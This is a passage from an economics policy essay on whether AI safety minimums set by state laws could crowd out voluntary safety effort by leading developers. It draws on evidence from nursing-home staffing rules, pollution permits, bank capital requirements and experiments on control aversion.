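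In practice, a deployer usually sees a model and its price before committing to it, and can often switch to another developer's model, which is closer to the timing Tsoy assumes. But Tsoy's result also requires the deployer to know how safe the model is. If the deployer can't tell, a developer that skimps on safety may collect the same fee as one that doesn't.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model covers only frequent, smaller errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Tsoy assumes that these errors become predictably rarer as developers collect more safety data. A deployer can learn from such errors and estimate what they will cost, but it has no comparable record for an AI model that helps someone build a weapon. The finding that minimums never reduce safety investment therefore doesn't apply to the risks that the state laws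 target.

### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

There are so few frontier developers that each has reason to respond to what the others do, which fits all of these models and so doesn't settle which one applies. Developers publish prices and cut them to win customers, which resembles price competition. They also have to secure chips and data centers in advance, which limits how much they can sell and resembles quantity competition. With three or more firms, the direction of the leader's response depends on which kind of competition dominates. Since the response is small in either case, the number of rivals probably doesn't decide whether leaders stay above a legal minimum.

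Whether buyers can observe safety matters more. In Ronnen's model, the leader improves its product because buyers notice the improvement and pay for it. Someone choosing an AI model can look up its price and test its speed and ability, but can't easily check how well the developer has protected the weights against theft. If a rival's safety improves, a leader that wants to stand out again may do better by making its model more capable. The leader's safety could then stay the same while competition over capability intensifies. The state laws could counteract this if the frameworks and risk summaries they require let buyers tell careful developers from careless ones.

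When buyers are poorly informed, even a minimum below every firm's current level can change what firms do, because buyers then know how bad a product could be. Garella gives an example in which buyers are unsure about a new entrant. The minimum makes them trust the entrant more, and the established firm, which has the better product, lowers its quality. In another example, buyers are equally unsure about two firms with the same costs, and the minimum can raise the quality of both. This suggests that an AI safety minimum that every developer already exceeds would help little-known developers most and could weaken the advantage a company like Anthropic gets from a reputation for caution.

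Firms in an industry can also share a reputation. *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality* (McQuade, Salant and Winfree, 2009) models products such as fruit and vegetables, whose buyers can't judge quality before buying or identify the producer. In the model, a careful producer shares the credit for its quality with its rivals, so producers have less reason to take care, and a minimum quality standard improves welfare. AI users normally know whose model they are using, so a developer can earn its own reputation. But a disaster at one company could damage public trust in all of them, and to that extent the leader gains when the law makes its rivals more careful.

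These models fit AI worst on the question of who suffers the harm. Companies in the models invest in safety because customers pay for it or because accidents cost them money. A catastrophe caused by an AI system would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developer, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. A purely commercial company would therefore do too little about such a risk, with or without a law. Ronnen points out that the case for a minimum is stronger when better products also benefit people other than the buyer, as safety products do. But some developers work on catastrophic risks anyway, probably in part from motives the models leave out, such as the convictions of their staff. The models can't predict whether a law would weaken those motives.

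All of the models also assume that the minimum is a measurable level and that companies meet it. If a careless developer can comply with the state laws by publishing a thin framework, without becoming much safer, its rivals have little reason to change their own safety levels, and neither the increase Ronnen predicts nor the decrease Scarpa predicts would follow.

Because the state laws regulate developers, they avoid the specific mistake that Laufer and colleagues describe. In their example, a minimum of 0.30 for the developer alone would raise final safety from 0.50 to 0.55, since the deployer would still add its 0.25. In Tsoy's model, deployers would cut back instead and total safety might not change, but final safety would not fall in either model.

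The EU is more complicated because its rules for frontier developers and its postponed rules for high-risk systems address mostly different harms, so the two together don't necessarily regulate the whole chain for a particular harm. For hiring bias, most of the burden will fall on the companies that build and use the hiring software, much as in the example with a minimum for the deployer alone. If that minimum is a little below what the market would have produced, and the developer's income doesn't depend on how biased its model is, the developer could leave the problem to its customers.

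## What happened to firms already above the minimum in other industries

Nursing homes offer the most direct test of whether firms above a minimum come down to it. American states have introduced, raised, lowered and abolished staffing minimums for them at different times, and regular inspections record each home's staffing before and after these changes. Families also find it hard to judge a home's quality, partly because many residents have dementia and can't report how well the staff look after them. Buyers have similar trouble judging the safety of an AI model.

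The minimums are set in hours of nursing care per resident per day. If a home has 80 residents and its nursing staff work a total of 240 hours a day, it provides 3.0 hours. Registered nurses have the most training and cost the most, followed by licensed practical nurses. Aides, who get 75 hours of training, cost the least and do most of the everyday work such as washing and feeding residents.

### New minimums in New Mexico and Vermont

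New Mexico set a minimum of 2.5 hours in August 2000, and Vermont set one of 3.0 hours in December 2001. Until then, nursing homes in both states only had to meet federal rules, which require a licensed nurse on duty at all times and otherwise "sufficient" staff. Their earlier staffing therefore shows roughly what they chose. They also had little chance to adjust beforehand, since New Mexico's governor had vetoed a staffing bill in 1997 and Vermont's regulators announced their plan only about five months before it took effect.

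In the two states, 104 homes stayed open from two and a half years before the rules until four years after. The table groups them by their average staffing before the rules.

| Homes | Number | Staffing before, relative to the minimum | Estimated effect of the rule | Staffing after, relative to the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the minimum | 42 | about 0.2 hours below | +0.31 hours | about 0.1 above |
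| At the minimum or up to 10% above | 21 | slightly above | comparison group | slightly above |
| More than 10% above | 41 | about 0.9 above | −0.30 hours | about 0.6 above |

The effects are difference-in-differences estimates. They compare each group with the homes just above the minimum, which didn't need to change their staffing and didn't change it significantly.

The well-staffed homes gave up about a third of their margin above the minimum. They lost 0.30 hours, or 18 minutes, per resident per day, which in a home with 80 residents would be three eight-hour shifts a day. About a third of the lost hours came from registered and practical nurses and the rest from aides. The homes also relied less on contract nurses, which suggests that they let temporary staff go before permanent employees.

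Staffing at the well-staffed homes moved down toward the level of the others but did not bunch at the minimum. The gap between the well-staffed and poorly staffed groups shrank from about 1.1 hours to about 0.5. But staffing fell at almost as many homes as it rose, and by almost the same amount, so the average across homes, counting each equally, rose by only about 0.01 hours (less than a minute) relative to the comparison group.

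The rules may have moved nurses from some homes to others. When 42 homes in two small states all need more staff, they compete for the same workers, and well-staffed homes may lose some of theirs even if they care about quality as much as before. AI safety researchers are scarce too, so a law that makes careless developers hire them could draw some away from careful ones.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.30 estimate runs from about 0.07 to 0.53 hours, so the well-staffed homes may have lost less than a tenth of their margin or more than half of it.

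Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a home normally provides 3.2 hours, but inspectors recorded 3.6 in two unusually good years. It would be grouped with the well-staffed homes and then drop back to 3.2, with or without a law. Poorly staffed homes would seem to improve for the same reason. Averaging several inspections reduces this problem. The fall also persists, though its size varies, when homes are grouped by their first inspection alone, which leaves time for some of the drop to happen before the rule. The best check would be whether the best-staffed homes in states without a new rule also fell back.

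More seriously, the fall is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for a separate trend over time in each state. Well-staffed homes may have been cutting back for local reasons, or 41 homes in two states may be too few to distinguish a trend from the effect of a rule.

The cuts did no clear harm to residents. At the well-staffed homes, bedsores and the use of feeding tubes didn't change significantly. Physical restraints became less common. So did contractures, in which joints stiffen for lack of movement, but they returned to their old level by the fourth year. Having fewer nurses is unlikely to have improved care, so these measures may be too crude to detect what the nurses contributed. But the last 18 minutes may also have contributed little, in which case the loss of overcompliance mattered little.

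### Stricter minimums in other states

The same pattern appears in two larger states that made existing minimums stricter. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) compared California and Ohio with states that didn't change their rules. The quarter of homes with the lowest staffing beforehand added registered nurses and aides, while the quarter with the highest staffing cut aides' hours. Under a 1999 law, California had raised its minimum from 2.7 to 3.2 hours. Nearly three quarters of its homes were below the new level, so its best-staffed quarter was roughly the group that already complied.

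Unlike in New Mexico and Vermont, average staffing clearly rose, by 5 percent. Whatever the best-staffed homes cut, the others added more.

California raised its minimum again in 2018, from 3.2 to 3.5 hours, and added a separate minimum of 2.4 hours for aides. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared the state with neighbors that didn't change their rules. Total staffing rose by 0.184 hours, or 4.8 percent, and aides' time by 0.15 hours, or 6.5 percent. These percentages imply that the average home already provided about 3.8 hours in total, which was above the new minimum, but only about 2.3 hours from aides. So the aide rule probably forced most homes to act. Homes above the total minimum could have cut nurses to pay for more aides, but total staffing rose by slightly more than aides' time, so on average they didn't.

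Even so, only about 70 percent of homes met the aide rule in 2019, and 90 percent met the total staffing rule. Tougher enforcement may also explain part of the increase. According to the California Department of Public Health's *AFL 18 27*, the state had been auditing random samples of homes, and in July 2018 it began unannounced visits to all of them.

A newer study by Rachel Werner and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in March 2026, covers nearly 6,900 nursing homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023. Half of those states had no staffing minimum. Minimums raised staffing and didn't cause closures, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health policy institute that Werner directs. Labor costs rose by roughly $273,000 a year per home, but net patient revenue rose by about $546,000. Werner calls the extra revenue a bit of a mystery. Homes may have taken in more patients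 covered by Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, which pays better. States may also have raised payments through Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

These averages show that any staffing cuts at the best-staffed homes didn't cancel the gains elsewhere, but they can't show whether those homes made cuts. The near-zero net effect in New Mexico and Vermont therefore looks like the exception, though cuts at well-staffed homes may well be common.

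### What homes bought to meet the rule

Most staffing minimums count an hour of an aide's time the same as an hour of a registered nurse's, so the cheapest way to comply is to hire aides. Chen and Grabowski found that professional nurses became a smaller share of the direct-care staff in California and Ohio. Nursing homes there also cut support staff who didn't provide direct care, because the rule didn't count them.

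Poorly staffed homes in New Mexico cut registered nurses' time by about 0.07 hours while their total staffing rose. Those in Vermont added about 0.1 hours of registered nurses' time. The rules don't explain the difference, since both states counted all nursing staff together.

Werner and colleagues found that practical nurses and aides, rather than registered nurses, accounted for most of the increase in the 22 states. LeadingAge, a trade association for providers of care to older people, notes that the study didn't examine whether homes saved money on housekeeping, food or activities. Such savings would be diversion, as in the example of the three developers. A home that was always above the minimum could make the same cuts without reducing its official margin.

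*Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, which covers the whole country from 1996 to 2005, found that the effect of a staffing minimum depended heavily on which hours the law counted. When a state raised its minimum for licensed nurses by half an hour, quality of care rose by 25 percent, mainly because low-quality homes improved. Minimums for direct-care staff in general had no significant effect on quality.

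Other evidence on care is mixed. Chen and Grabowski found fewer citations for severe deficiencies and improvement in some conditions that need intensive nursing. After California's earlier increase, aides' hours rose by 10 percent on average, and by up to 30 percent at some homes, with no detectable effect on patients' health. Bowblis and Brunt found improvement on only three of 13 measures after the 2018 increase, and two of those three results were of borderline statistical significance.

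Some nursing homes avoided the rules by staying below a size cutoff. California requires round-the-clock registered nurses at homes with at least 100 beds. *Avoiding Regulation* (Cheng and League, 2026) found in historical records that homes were 158 times as likely to report 99 beds as 100. *California nursing homes cluster just below a staffing-rule cutoff* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that the rule restricted capacity and produced little extra registered-nurse staffing at the homes that stayed above the cutoff. The state AI laws also have cutoffs, for training computation and revenue. A developer close to either cutoff might hold back or restructure to stay below it, but the leading developers are much too large to avoid the laws this way.

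### Lowering or removing a minimum

Removing a minimum should allow some good firms to improve if it had been holding them back, and bad firms to get worse if it had been keeping their standards up. Florida came close to testing this in 2022, when it cut the minimum for nursing home aides from 2.5 hours of care per resident per day to 2.0. The overall requirement stayed at 3.6 hours, but homes could now meet part of it with other employees, such as feeding assistants.

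Staffing in Florida nursing homes fell when the state lowered its minimum for aides' time. Between April 2021 and October 2022, aides' time fell from 2.55 hours to 2.33, and total nursing time fell from 3.93 hours to 3.60, according to *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025). Emergency visits and hospital stays increased. Before the change, the average home was only 0.05 hours above the aide minimum, so homes had probably been clustering close to it. Afterward, the average was 0.33 hours above the new minimum.

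By October 2022, aides' time had fallen by less than half as much as the requirement, which dropped from 2.5 hours to 2.0. This fits the simple benchmark, in which homes that had been forced up to 2.5 hours fall back to whatever level they prefer, better than it fits a minimum that simply attracts firms, which would have pulled homes toward 2.0 hours. However, some homes may still have been adjusting at that point. By July 2024, only one in 20 Florida homes was below the new minimum, but four in five would have failed the old, stricter rules, Medical Xpress (2024) reported. So about three in four homes were between the two standards.

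Peterson and Jester's abstract mentions no control group, and the period they studied overlaps the pandemic, when nursing homes everywhere struggled to keep staff. Residents lost 0.33 hours of care, 0.22 from aides and 0.11 from licensed nurses. Florida didn't reduce its requirement for licensed nurses, so something besides the law seems to have contributed to the decline.

Missouri abolished its staffing ratio for nursing homes, and staffing there did not decline, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy. This finding comes from case studies of states that had recently changed their ratios, commissioned by ASPE, the policy research office of the federal health department. The case studies recorded the perceived effects of each change, so they are weaker evidence than a statistical comparison. Still, the result makes sense if most nursing homes already exceeded the ratio, because removing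 a minimum that they already exceed may have little effect.

There is no sign in either state that homes increased their staffing after the requirement ended. This is evidence against the idea that the minimums had been suppressing a lot of voluntary effort, unless suppressed effort doesn't return once the requirement ends.

### Paper mills far below their pollution limits

Some industries stay well above their minimums for decades. American pulp and paper mills discharge waste into rivers under permits that limit the monthly amount. A limit on pollution is in effect a minimum for cleanliness, so a mill exceeds that minimum when it pollutes less than its permit allows.

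Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, tracked two pollutants from 251 large mills in 28 states over 14 years between 1990 and 2004. On average, the mills released about 30 percent of the suspended solids their permits allowed and less than 40 percent of the organic waste, which uses up oxygen in the water as it decays. In a typical month, only about 1 percent of mills exceeded a limit.

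Shimshack and Ward tested the usual economic view that tougher enforcement affects only firms that break the rule or might break it. In the year after regulators fined a mill, discharges at other mills in the state fell by about 6 percent for organic waste and 8 percent for solids. There were only 39 such fines, averaging about $32,700, or roughly one for every 15 months in which a mill was over a limit.

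Shimshack and Ward also compared the cleanest and dirtiest parts of the industry to see whether the worst polluters accounted for the whole drop. Discharges fell at every level they examined. Even mills dirtier than 90 percent of the others were releasing only about three quarters of the organic waste their limits allowed. The dirtier mills responded most, and their drop in solids was more than two and a half times as large as that of the cleanest quarter.

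A fine might coincide with a recession or a change in local politics that would have reduced pollution anyway. To check for this, Shimshack and Ward randomly reassigned the fines to other mills, and the effect disappeared. A simple comparison of average discharges in the year before and the year after each fine gave similar results, with falls of 5.2 percent for organic waste and 9.6 percent for solids.

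One reason a mill releasing 40 percent of the waste it is allowed would care about a fine on its neighbor is that it can't fully control its own releases. Mills break down waste with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature, acidity and light. Equipment also fails, and people make mistakes. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills that normally released less than half of what they were allowed.

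Suppose the limit is 100 units and a mill's monthly discharges follow a bell curve around its target, with a standard deviation of 20. The mill will exceed the limit in about 31 percent of months if it aims for 90, and in about 2 percent if it aims for 60. Suppose also that a fine is $30,000 and regulators fine one violation in 15, so each violation costs $2,000 on average. Aiming for 60 instead of 90 then saves the mill about $570 a month in expected fines. If the mill sees another mill fined and concludes that regulators have become twice as strict, the expected saving doubles, and it has a reason to aim lower still. A mill with perfectly steady discharges would have no such reason, because it could aim for 99 and never exceed the limit.

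In Shimshack and Ward's model, the expected cost of polluting slightly more is the chance that a violation leads to a fine, multiplied by how much the expected penalty grows when a mill aims to discharge more. For organic waste, mills whose expected penalty would grow more responded more strongly to fines, as the theory predicts. For solids, a mill's risk of violating the solids limit explained little. Mills with a high risk of exceeding the organic waste limit did reduce solids more, probably because the same treatment removes both. A firm can therefore end up far above one minimum as a side effect of trying to meet another.

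The permits may not have caused all of the overcompliance. Shimshack and Ward explain how the margin changes from year to year, but not why it is so large. Other researchers point to customers and neighbors who care about pollution, or to companies buying larger treatment equipment than they need in case limits become stricter. The study also has no comparison group of mills without limits, so it can't show what the mills would have done without any law. But it does show that a legal minimum can give firms above it a reason to go further, which is the opposite of crowding out.

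### Banks and child-care centers

Bank regulation creates a similar incentive. Capital is roughly the money shareholders stand to lose before depositors and other lenders do. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank needs common equity of at least 4.5 percent of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. It needs another 2.5 percent to avoid restrictions on dividends and bonuses. Regulators add surcharges for the largest banks, and most banks hold more capital than the combined requirements.

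A minimum capital requirement affects even banks that are well above it, because losses are unpredictable and new capital is expensive to raise after one. Suppose a bank must hold 7 percent and chooses to hold 10. If it loses 3 percent, it still complies. After the same loss, a bank that held only 7 percent would have to stop paying dividends just when investors were most nervous. If the requirement rose to 8 percent, the bank with 10 percent would still comply, but it would need 11 percent to keep the same margin.

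The capital a bank holds above the required minimum protects it from breaking the rule, but may not make it safe enough for everyone else. Several banks that failed or needed rescue in 2008 had reported capital well above the minimum shortly before.

*The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* (Hotz and Xiao, 2011) found that state minimum standards for child care reduced the number of centers, especially in poorer areas, and raised the quality of the remaining care, especially in richer areas. The study followed individual centers and local markets over time to separate the effects of regulation from lasting differences between states.

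Average quality can rise because centers improve or because the worst ones close, so an increase doesn't prove that good centers got better. But it does make a general decline toward the minimum unlikely. The harm fell on poorer families, some of whom lost a center they could afford. Frontier AI has far fewer firms, so the exit of even one developer would either increase or decrease the pressure on the others.

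### Why some firms keep their margin

The mills and banks stayed well above their minimums, while the well-staffed nursing homes cut staffing part of the way toward theirs. One difference is how much control a firm has over what the law measures. A bank can't choose its losses and a mill can't fully control its bacteria, so both need a margin for bad luck. A nursing home decides how many people to put on each shift, so it needs only a small margin in case someone calls in sick. New Mexico's and Vermont's poorly staffed homes stopped only about 0.1 hours above the minimum.

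By this measure, the state AI laws look more like staffing rules than pollution limits. A developer knows whether it has published a framework and filed a report on time. It might include more in the framework than it thinks the law requires, in case an official disagrees, but it doesn't need to do much more safety work to be confident that it complies. By contrast, the ban on "unreasonable risk" in New York's original bill would have given a cautious company a reason to reduce risk well below the level it thought the law allowed, because no developer can be sure how its model will behave once millions of people use it, or how a court will judge it afterward.

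A margin for bad luck is worth having only if breaking the rule has consequences. In earlier work on water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year. Enforcement of staffing rules has often been much weaker. Medical Xpress reported that New York State cited more than 400 of its roughly 600 nursing homes for understaffing, but its governor declared a labor shortage that let homes ask for lower fines or none. A home that sees most of its competitors miss the minimum has little reason to worry about falling slightly short, and even less reason to pay for a margin. There are so few frontier AI developers that all of them would hear about a fine on any one, but its effect on their behavior would depend on whether they expected to be fined next.

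Someone also has to pay for quality above the minimum. Medicaid covers most nursing-home residents at a rate the state sets, so a home usually earns no more for a Medicaid resident when it hires another nurse. In New Mexico and Vermont, Medicaid covered about 60 percent of residents at the well-staffed homes and 73 percent at the poorly staffed ones. Nearly half of the well-staffed homes were nonprofits, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. The homes staffed above the minimum thus tended to have better-paying residents or owners with aims besides profit.

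Hackmann (2019), in *Incentivizing Better Quality of Care*, estimated from Pennsylvania data that nursing homes would employ 8.8 percent more skilled nurses per resident if Medicaid paid 10 percent more, while policies that increased competition between homes had only a small effect. AI developers, by contrast, set their own prices and can charge more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. But few customers have a reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, so for that part of their safety work, developers are more like nursing homes that depend on Medicaid.

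Customers can reward only the quality they can see. The federal government publishes star ratings for nursing homes, and in 2018 it began to downgrade homes that didn't have a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day. Compliance and staffing both rose, according to *Assessing the impact of enforcement and compliance with minimum staffing standards*. The legal requirement hadn't changed, but missing it now hurt a home's public rating. Star ratings can also recognize a home for exceeding a minimum, while a list of violations shows only where homes fell short. Customers can also read the frameworks that AI developers must publish, but comparing them takes expertise, and a long document may describe weak protections. Publication alone therefore probably helps a careful developer less than a good rating helps a careful nursing home.

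## Whether being required to act weakens the will to do more

Many of the well-staffed nursing homes in New Mexico and Vermont were nonprofits, which probably hired some of their extra nurses out of conviction. Psychologists have long argued that orders can weaken conviction, so that people who did something willingly may do less of it once it is required. This fall in voluntary effort, caused by the requirement itself, is called crowding out. Companies also have strategic reasons for how much they do. Some do extra to keep a law from passing, and some hold back because regulators might turn their best practice into a rule.

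### A minimum imposed by a principal

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, with a game between an agent, who starts with 120 points, and a principal, who starts with none. The principal first chooses whether to require the agent to give a minimum number of points or leave the choice open. The agent then decides how many points to give up, and the principal receives two points for each. A selfish agent would give nothing if free to choose and exactly the minimum if not. A generous agent who wanted to give 40 should give 40 either way, because a minimum of 10 wouldn't constrain them. On that reasoning, a principal can only gain by imposing the minimum.

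*Finding the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2013) reports that in Kosfeld and Falk's experiment, agents gave an average of 23 points to principals who left them free and 17.5 to principals who imposed a minimum of 10. Each point given was worth two to the principal, so principals who imposed the minimum earned an average of 35 points instead of 46. Most agents gave less under control, and most of those who reacted badly took the minimum as a sign of distrust. When Kosfeld and Falk varied the size of the minimum, the loss was statistically significant for weak minimums but not for relatively strong ones.

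*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants. Many agents again gave less under control, but usually not by enough to leave the principal worse off. In an extra experiment, 228 people received a flat fee regardless of how they played, and the hidden costs of control outweighed its benefits. That result is a reason to be careful with surveys in which people predict, with no money at stake, how they would react to a rule.

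Kessler and Leider describe two more attempts that failed to establish that control hurts principals overall. One, by Hagemann, found a gap of 5.3 points, almost the same as the original 5.5, but had only 30 agents per treatment, probably too few to tell such a gap from chance. The other, by Schnedler and Vadovic, found slightly higher average effort under control. These studies do generally confirm that some people give more than the minimum when free but exactly the minimum when someone imposes it, so for them the minimum becomes a maximum.

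To find out when the effect is large enough to matter, Kessler and Leider set a minimum of only 4 points and let pairs agree beforehand, without obligation, that the agent would give 40. Imposing the minimum hurt principals only when four conditions held together:

1. The pair already had a norm of high effort.
2. The principal imposed the minimum alone, and it restricted only the agent.
3. The minimum was too weak to force much effort.
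4. The agent was someone who didn't impose the minimum when playing the principal.

The state AI laws meet the first and third conditions fairly well, at least for the leading developers, which were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. They meet the second only in part, because a legislature doesn't need the companies' consent, though it does put the same duty on all large developers. The fourth condition has only a loose counterpart, but a company like Anthropic, which circulated its own draft of a federal bill, is unlikely to take regulation as an insult.

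The effect of a minimum also depends on who imposes it. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, added a version of the experiment in which a third person, who received a fixed $5 and had no stake in the result, decided whether the agent had to give at least 10. Far fewer agents in this version reduced their effort in response to control, and the principal clearly benefited from it. Agents who faced the minimum gave about the same on average regardless of who had imposed it. Agents who were left free gave more if the principal had chosen to trust them than if the third person had chosen not to impose the minimum. Burdin and colleagues conclude that agents reward trust more than they punish distrust.

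They mention governments as an example of such a third party. A legislature isn't fully neutral, since it acts for the people a catastrophe would hurt, but developers seldom exceed the minimum to repay the legislature for its trust. Two other experiments suggest that a statute should provoke less resentment than a boss's orders. De Chiara, in *Control Aversion in Hierarchies*, finds a stronger reaction when a direct superior imposes control than when a more distant one does, and *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* finds that impersonal rules reduce the hidden costs. The risk may be greater inside the company, because safety researchers come under a direct superior's control if managers respond to the law by telling them which tests to run and in what format.

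### Compulsory contributions to a common good

A law that binds every developer looks more like a public goods game in which all players face the same minimum. *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level* (Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with such a game. Each member of a group of four has 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Every token contributed gives each member 0.6 tokens, including the contributor, so the group receives 2.4 in total. A selfish player contributes nothing, although everyone would be better off if everyone contributed everything. At a university in Beijing, 144 people made this choice once without a minimum and once with a minimum of either 2 or 7 tokens, in varying order.

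| Minimum | Participants, by what they gave without it | Average without the minimum | Average with the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 tokens | 2 or less | 0.36 | 4.50 |
| 2 tokens | More than 2 | 10.76 | 9.10 |
| 2 tokens | Everyone | 7.58 | 7.69 |
| 7 tokens | 7 or less | 2.90 | 9.40 |
| 7 tokens | More than 7 | 12.40 | 12.00 |
| 7 tokens | Everyone | 8.44 | 10.92 |

The low minimum compressed contributions and produced almost no gain, much like the staffing rules in New Mexico and Vermont. About one in six of the people who had given more than 2 tokens dropped to exactly 2. The high minimum raised the average by about 2.5 tokens, and the small fall among generous participants wasn't statistically significant. Kocher and colleagues suggest that a minimum acts as a reference point, so a low one reduces giving by people who would otherwise have given far more.

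Some of this, including the drop in giving among the most generous participants, could be regression to the mean. Participants who had given almost nothing gave 4.50 tokens when they had to give only 2, and the rule doesn't obviously explain the extra giving. In a second experiment, one randomly chosen member of each group decided whether the minimum applied, and the generous participants' giving didn't fall significantly under either minimum.

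In *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025) gave 309 people in the Czech Republic 1,000 koruna each (about €40) to keep or spend on canceling permits to emit carbon dioxide. Each participant's choice had a one-in-ten chance of taking effect. A minimum of 100 koruna lowered average giving from 344 to 320, while a minimum of 300 raised it to 411. When chance decided which minimum applied, people who had been giving more than 100 cut their contributions from 439 to 398 on average under the low minimum, and those who had been giving more than 300 cut theirs from 552 to 521 under the high one. Both groups cut the amount they gave above the minimum by about an eighth.

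Random variation is a weaker explanation here, because hardly anyone who started at or below the low minimum went above it. But all the participants chose freely before they faced the minimums, so their enthusiasm may have faded over time. Kocher and colleagues varied the order and found that it made no significant difference.

The generous participants also expected the others in their group to give 20 percent less under the low minimum, but average giving fell by only about 4 percent. Abraham and colleagues think this pessimism may have caused some of the cuts, though they can't rule out that people who planned to give less assumed that others would too. If beliefs do matter, publishing safety frameworks could help, because a developer that can read its rivals' frameworks has less reason to assume that they have all dropped to the minimum.

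Other experiments did not find this effect. Martinsson and Persson (2016), in *Public Goods and Minimum Provision Levels*, report that a binding minimum made free riders contribute more without crowding out others' voluntary contributions. In *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*, minimums acted as a norm and could raise average contributions, especially when richer participants had higher minimums. The state AI laws also scale duties with means, though crudely, with heavier duties beginning at $500 million in revenue.

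### From students to companies

Laboratory experiments are good evidence that some people respond to a required minimum by doing less, but they are poor evidence of how much less a company would do. In the experiments, a student decides alone, within minutes, about a small sum. A company's safety effort depends on budgets, contracts, hiring and arguments among executives, most of which are unrelated to how anyone feels about being required to act. The experiments also leave out customers and competitors to isolate one motive.

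The results apply best to individuals within a company, such as founders who care about catastrophic risk or researchers who accepted lower pay to work on it. If those people lose motivation, a safety team can get worse without getting smaller. Unlike the students, though, they can leave for a developer that takes the work more seriously, and their employers know it.

The minimums in these games are also plain numbers, such as 2 tokens, that participants can fall back to. A duty to publish a framework sets no such number, so developers may instead anchor on the thinnest framework that a rival has published without getting into trouble, if they anchor on anything.

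### Doing more to keep a law from passing

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid regulation. A technical director of the American appliance makers' association once said the only way to avoid government rules was to move faster than the government. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) turned this idea into an economic model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organize and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, the firms lobby against them, and the outcome determines how much more the firms have to cut.

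Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 30. The public would campaign, for a net gain of 20. But if firms voluntarily provide safety worth 20, the law would add only 30, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The public then has no reason to campaign, and firms provide safety worth 20 instead of 50. If the campaign would cost 60, the public wouldn't start one, so firms would have no reason to do anything voluntarily. In the full model, very cheap campaigns can also end voluntary effort, because it becomes too expensive for firms to keep the public satisfied.

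Maxwell and colleagues looked at 17 toxic chemicals whose release was unregulated at the time. American firms cut their releases by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. They also allowed for the possibility that pollution leads people to join such groups. But states with many conservationists may differ in other ways, such as in what customers will tolerate. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon mentions another explanation, that pollution is a symptom of inefficient production, so reducing it also saves money.

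A federal mandate probably contributed to those cuts. From 1987, firms had to disclose their toxic releases, and in the following years the states with the highest releases per dollar of output moved closer to the rest, except for Montana. Maxwell and colleagues cautiously conclude that disclosure made the threat of regulation more serious. Requiring firms to publish their emissions, without limiting them, may therefore have led firms to do more than any law required. The state AI laws also mostly impose duties to publish, but safety frameworks are much harder to compare than tons of a chemical.

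Once a law passes, firms may see little point in continuing what they did to prevent it. But a firm trying to avoid a law normally offers less than the law would require, so the law should still raise its effort. In the example, the firms provided 20 to avoid a law requiring 50, so that law would have made them do more. Effort could fall if the legislature passes a milder law than the firms had feared, as New York did when it dropped its ban on unreasonable risk. A developer that had improved its safety to show that the ban was unnecessary may now exceed the legal minimum and have one less reason to keep doing so.

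Firms still have a reason to do more than the law requires if a stricter rule could be proposed again. Maxwell and colleagues cite models in which a firm already under price regulation lowers its prices voluntarily, for fear of a review that would cut them further. A second campaign can also be cheaper than the first. If a compromise law leaves the public 15 short of what it wanted, a new campaign that costs 30 isn't worth starting. But if the advocates already have staff and allies and can run it for 10, firms have to provide another 5 to make the campaign not worth running.

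AI developers face a real threat of further regulation. A New York bill would order regulators to set minimum standards for frameworks, and Governor Newsom has proposed baseline safety standards in California. A federal ceiling like the one in the FRONTIER Act would weaken that threat because, on the subjects the ceiling covered, developers would have to worry only about Congress, which passes such laws much less readily than California does.

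### When going beyond the rule changes the rule

In the Soviet economy, a factory that beat its production target could expect a higher target the next year, so its managers learned not to beat it by much. Economists call this the ratchet effect. An AI developer has the same worry if regulators require the industry's best practice once companies adopt it. Adopting a new safeguard shows that it is feasible and affordable, so the company may lose the freedom to drop it.

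Suppose a new test costs developer A $10 million a year and brings in $12 million from customers who value it, but has an even chance of proving useless after a year and bringing in nothing. If A can drop the test, it gains $2 million in the first year and an average of $1 million in the second, for a total of $3 million. If regulators make the test compulsory after the first year, A has an even chance in the second year of gaining $2 million or losing $10 million. That is an average loss of $4 million, which turns the two-year total into a loss of $2 million. A therefore won't introduce the test, although it would have done so if regulators had promised not to require it.

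But the rule would bind A's rivals too. They would have to build the test from scratch, perhaps at much higher cost, and might have to delay their models or raise their prices. If A gains more than $2 million as a result, the test is worth introducing after all. If A gains more than $5 million, the prospect of a rule makes the test more attractive. Accepting a burden because it weighs more heavily on competitors is known as raising rivals' costs.

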